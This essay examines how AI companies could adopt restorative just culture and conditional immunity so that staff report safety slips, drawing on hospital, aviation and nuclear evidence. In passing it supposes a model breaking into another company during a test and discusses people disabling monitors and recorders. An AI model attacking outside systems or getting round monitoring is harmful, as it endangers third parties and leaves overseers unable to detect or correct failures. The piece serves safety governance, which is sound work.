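Dekker favours *restorative just culture*, in which people respond to an incident by asking who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it, before asking which rule somebody broke. In *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), Kaur, de Boer and colleagues studied what happened when Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust in the Liverpool region with about 8,000 staff, adopted the idea.

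The trust had an unusually high number of disciplinary cases in 2014 and at first tried to process them better and faster. When that didn't help, it changed its approach over 18 months. It stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved, and removed judgemental language from its policies.

Disciplinary cases and suspensions in its two operational units fell from 66 before the change to 37 after it. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378.

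These results are encouraging, but the study could not establish that the new approach caused them. It had no comparison trust, and reports seem to have started rising before 2016, when the paper says the new culture was introduced. Kaur and colleagues assumed that the true number of incidents had stayed about the same, so they could not rule out that some of the extra reports came from extra incidents. Suspensions fell partly because the trust had decided to stop suspending people. The paper gives no figures on harm to patients.

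The researchers interviewed executives and managers, though the claim that staff felt safer was mostly about more junior employees. Dekker and two of the trust's executives were among the paper's authors. The researchers estimated that the new culture saved the trust about £2.5 million, assuming that it accounted for half of the total savings. After their corrections, annual salary costs were £157 million in each of the two years before the change, then £143 million and £154 million, so most of the apparent saving on salaries came from a single year.

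Northumbria University, which runs courses on the method with the trust, later reported that disciplinary investigations there had fallen by 85 per cent and suspensions by 95 per cent, although the workforce had more than doubled. The safest conclusion is that a large employer can discipline far fewer people without its staff reporting less. That should reassure an AI company that fears disorder, but it is weak evidence of how many failures the company would prevent.

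### Five cases at an AI company

The table applies three ways of judging to five invented cases. "Marx's test" is whether the person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

| Case | Fixed penalty | Substitution test | Marx's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer leaves a test environment connected to the internet and reports it at once | Punish | Blameless, if colleagues could miss the same setting | Blameless |
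| The engineer notices the connection on the first day but hides it for a month | Punish | Depends on whether colleagues would have hidden it too | At fault, if the engineer knew what the model might have done |
| An engineer skips a safety evaluation to meet a manager's deadline | Punish the engineer | Blameless, if colleagues would have given in too | Depends on what the engineer and the manager knew |
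| A researcher shares a sensitive file with an approved outside evaluator under unclear rules | Punish, if the company counts it as a breach | Depends on which colleagues the company asks | Usually blameless |
| An employee copies model weights for a competitor | Punish | At fault | At fault |

The engineer who reports at once would face only a fixed penalty. That should remain true even if the logs later show that the model broke into another company, because the engineer made the same slip either way. An AI company should therefore not exclude accidents, as aviation does.

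The company should judge the engineer's setting, which was a slip, separately from the choice to hide the connection. If the company has a history of punishing people who own up, most colleagues would have kept quiet too, so the silence is blameless under the substitution test. Marx's test is harsher, because for a month nobody could check whether the model had attacked anyone. The company can fairly punish the silence if it had offered immunity for a prompt report. If it had not, the company itself left the engineer to risk punishment by reporting.

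The skipped evaluation resembles the inspection without a work stand. The engineer wanted to do the job, but the manager allowed one day for an evaluation that takes three. The manager might also pass the substitution test, since another manager facing the same launch date would have done the same, and so might the executive who set the date. If everyone at a company takes the same shortcut, nobody fails the test. Relying on it would then excuse the gradual drift into unsafe habits that Barkett and colleagues describe.

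When someone breaks a safety rule, a company should ask what a colleague in the same position ought to have done as well as what they would have done, and should expect more of people with more power to change the release date. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. An engineer could then object without having to choose between skipping an evaluation and defying a manager. Recording a skipped evaluation as passed is much worse than only skipping it, because it misleads everyone who relies on the record.

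Dekker's objection matters most in the case of the shared file. Safety researchers who talk to the evaluator every week might all have sent it, while security engineers would probably have refused, so whoever picks the peers decides the case. A better question, taken from the NHS tool, is whether there was an agreed protocol that people found workable. If there wasn't, the inquiry should go on to examine the rules, unless there are signs of recklessness or malice. NHS England also recommends a just culture for data and cyber incidents, so the approach extends to work where confidentiality is important.

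Outsiders cannot tell whether Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI fits this case. A company can avoid many such disputes by naming someone who must respond within a day when employees ask what they may share.

Copying weights for a competitor is misconduct under all three approaches, and the company should call the police. But it may be unclear whether that is what happened. An engineer who copied weights to an unapproved machine to fix a bug over the weekend has broken the same rule and created a serious danger, but has not committed the same act. Someone has to establish which of the two happened before the company announces a theft.

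### A scheme of conditional immunity

An AI company could combine measures that other industries have used with some that nobody has properly tested. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Part | Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional immunity | No discipline or bad appraisal for an act that someone reports promptly and fully. Theft, intended harm, falsified records and reckless acts are excluded | Derailments fell significantly at two of four American railway sites. Reporting rose in Denmark, though other rules changed at the same time |
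| Deadline | Three working days after the person realises what happened | Aviation schemes allow between 24 hours and ten days. Nobody seems to have compared deadlines |
| Penalty for concealment | A separate sanction for hiding a known event, much smaller for those who come forward late | Economic theory supports it. Denmark introduced one together with immunity, so its separate effect is unknown |
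| Separate recipient | A reporting office outside line management and the security team | NASA and Denmark's air traffic service separate the two roles, but no study isolates the effect |
| Feedback | A reply within a week and a decision within a month | Many hospital staff say that a lack of feedback discourages them, but this is survey evidence |
| Independent review | A panel must approve any sanction before it takes effect | Arguments and examples of abuse, but no measured effect on reporting |

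The time limit for reporting should start when the person realises what happened. In American aviation, it can start earlier, when they should have realised. Some people will pretend to have only just noticed, and the logs will sometimes show that they knew before.

People who miss the deadline still need a reason to come forward, so the sanction for a late but voluntary report has to be very small compared with the sanction for being caught. With the figures used for the earlier inequality, an engineer who mildly prefers to report will do so only if confessing brings less than 15 per cent of the full sanction. When the scheme starts, the company could also give everyone a month to report old mistakes without penalty.

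The exclusion for reckless acts is necessary, but an engineer who fears that a manager will apply it too broadly may not report at all. The company should publish examples of what it considers reckless, and should have to prove that an engineer's act was reckless.

The reporting office must pass technical facts to the security team immediately, because a problem like a leaked password needs fixing before a committee can meet. The office should leave out the reporter's name, but colleagues may guess it, so the company also needs a rule, like the Federal Aviation Administration's, that a report can't be used as evidence against the person who made it.

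Companies should tell reporters what they changed in response to a report. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI have set routines for turning near misses into new evaluations and guidance. The proposal has no data behind it, but a new test is more likely than a note of thanks to persuade reporters that their effort was worthwhile.

The review panel could include someone who does the same kind of work as the accused, a member of the safety staff and a chair from outside the company. It should exclude anyone who wrote the disputed rule, set the deadline or led the investigation. The panel should give written reasons, and the company should publish summaries without names so that other staff can see what it punishes.

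Some British hospitals already have a weaker form of review. Barts Health in London uses a checklist to decide whether disciplinary action is needed, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, an interview published by the health service managers' union MiP, describes the problems that review is meant to prevent. It cites an official report by Bill Kirkup on another trust, LCH. Kirkup linked disciplinary cases to bullying by middle managers and found that staff were suspended for months without knowing why. Ethnic minority staff were also over-represented in disciplinary cases at Mersey Care, according to the interview. A panel could spot such a pattern, which a manager could not see from a single case.

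A company that suspects theft cannot wait for a panel before cutting off someone's access. But it can keep the person on full pay, explain the decision to them, and have the panel review it within days. At Mersey Care, managers meant suspension as a neutral precaution, but staff experienced it as punishment.

### Who checks that the scheme works?

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating a safety culture as something engineers can install, like an operating system. Many American hospitals adopted just culture without their staff noticing much difference, and an AI company could adopt a well-written immunity policy with the same result.

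Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors examine AI companies as a whole, including their safety culture. They found that outsiders mostly tested models and comparatively rarely assessed culture. Because culture changes slowly, they suggest reviewing it thoroughly once or twice a year. At the second of their four audit levels, auditors would interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to compare practice with policy. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that such an audit could cost a million dollars or more.

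Auditors of AI companies might find problems like those at Boeing, where some employees certified aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Brundage and colleagues report that in internal surveys at Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An auditor could ask engineers at an AI company about both, then read the year's disciplinary files to see how many of the people punished had reported themselves. Managers should not choose whom the auditor interviews, and the auditor should not get most of its income from one company.

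### Would immunity make people careless?

Nobody appears to have measured whether immunity makes staff less careful. The closest evidence is mixed. Derailments did not become more common at the railway sites that protected reporters, but university employees who clicked on a phishing test and faced no consequences became slightly more likely to click again.

Dekker argues that threats stop people from reporting errors but not from making them. He describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer holding two vials with the same yellow labels and caps. One drug paralyses a patient and the other reverses the paralysis, and the anaesthetist took the wrong one. Colleagues had made the same mistake and knew the danger, but none had spoken up. Separating the vials would probably do more good than telling each anaesthetist to be careful.

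This answer works for slips but not for the deliberate shortcuts that Wachter and Pronovost wanted hospitals to punish. A company could protect the first report of a shortcut and fix whatever made it tempting. The panel can then treat a repeat as reckless. An engineer who keeps making honest slips is a harder case. The company may have to stop them from running dangerous tests, which will feel like punishment even if it isn't meant as one, and some slips will go unreported as a result. The company can find out whether immunity is making people careless by comparing randomly chosen logs from before and after the scheme begins.

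### Could automatic monitoring replace reports?

AI companies can record far more of their work than hospitals can, and monitors can read those records day and night. As monitors improve, staff will have less need to report what a model did.

But a record of what happened may not reveal what somebody failed to do. Reason cites surveys in which nuclear industry bodies in the United States and Japan linked more than 70 per cent of human-factors problems in power plants to maintenance. Most of those maintenance problems involved leaving out a necessary step. Another analysis, of incident reports from aircraft maintenance workers, also found that omissions were the most common type of error. These studies are decades old and come from physical work, but skipping an evaluation is the same kind of mistake.

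Software can detect a missing step if someone has programmed it to check for that step. For example, a company could block every release until the system finds an evaluation record for that exact version of the model. It should do this wherever it can, because the safeguard works even if nobody has the courage to speak up. But the software will not detect the absence of a check that nobody thought to require, a reviewer who marks a transcript as read without reading it, or a manager who pressures staff in person to produce good results by a deadline.

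Monitoring also relies on the people it covers to leave it switched on. After a fatal airliner crash in New Zealand in 1995, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording for a case against the pilots. Dekker recounts that other pilots soon began disabling their recorders, until the country changed its rules on using the recordings. If security staff search engineers' logs for reasons to discipline them, engineers may likewise have their most sensitive conversations where they aren't recorded.

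### When one failure could be catastrophic

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and explained why in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and argued that this approach makes failures inevitable, with higher stakes as the technology becomes more capable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that a single human mistake cannot lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

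Robinson's argument seriously challenges any scheme for learning from mistakes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* acknowledges that incident reporting does not prevent hazards in advance, but says it helps limit further harm and expose weak controls. A company should not run a potentially catastrophic test on the assumption that it will learn from whatever goes wrong.

Layers of backup still need people who report when a layer has failed. Suppose a company has three independent safeguards, each failing in one dangerous test run out of a hundred. All three would fail together in about one such run in a million. If two are already broken and the engineers who know have not reported it, that rate rises to one in a hundred. Reason observed that many layers of defence make a system harder for its operators to understand, so such faults can stay hidden for years.

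The Soviet nuclear industry also shows what can happen when accidents go unreported. Reason quotes the nuclear engineer Medvedev, who wrote that for 35 years nobody in the industry told others about accidents at its power stations, so nobody learned from them. In 1986 Chernobyl's operators switched off one safety system after another to complete a test, in a reactor whose dangers they did not understand. Secrecy was one cause of the disaster, along with the reactor's flawed design, because it had left the operators little chance to learn from earlier mishaps.

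Higher stakes justify firmer rules for a few deliberate acts, such as switching off the monitor on a model that can break into computers, but not punishing an engineer who leaves a connection open by mistake and reports it. The more dangerous the model, the sooner the company needs that report. Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules and penalties would be enough, because organisations can drift towards disaster while everyone follows procedure. They want safety staff who can halt a release and cannot be overruled by the managers responsible for the schedule.

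No reporting scheme can help with a first failure that comes without warning. Before running a test that could cause such a failure, a company would have to show that each safeguard works on its own, and cancel the test if it could not.
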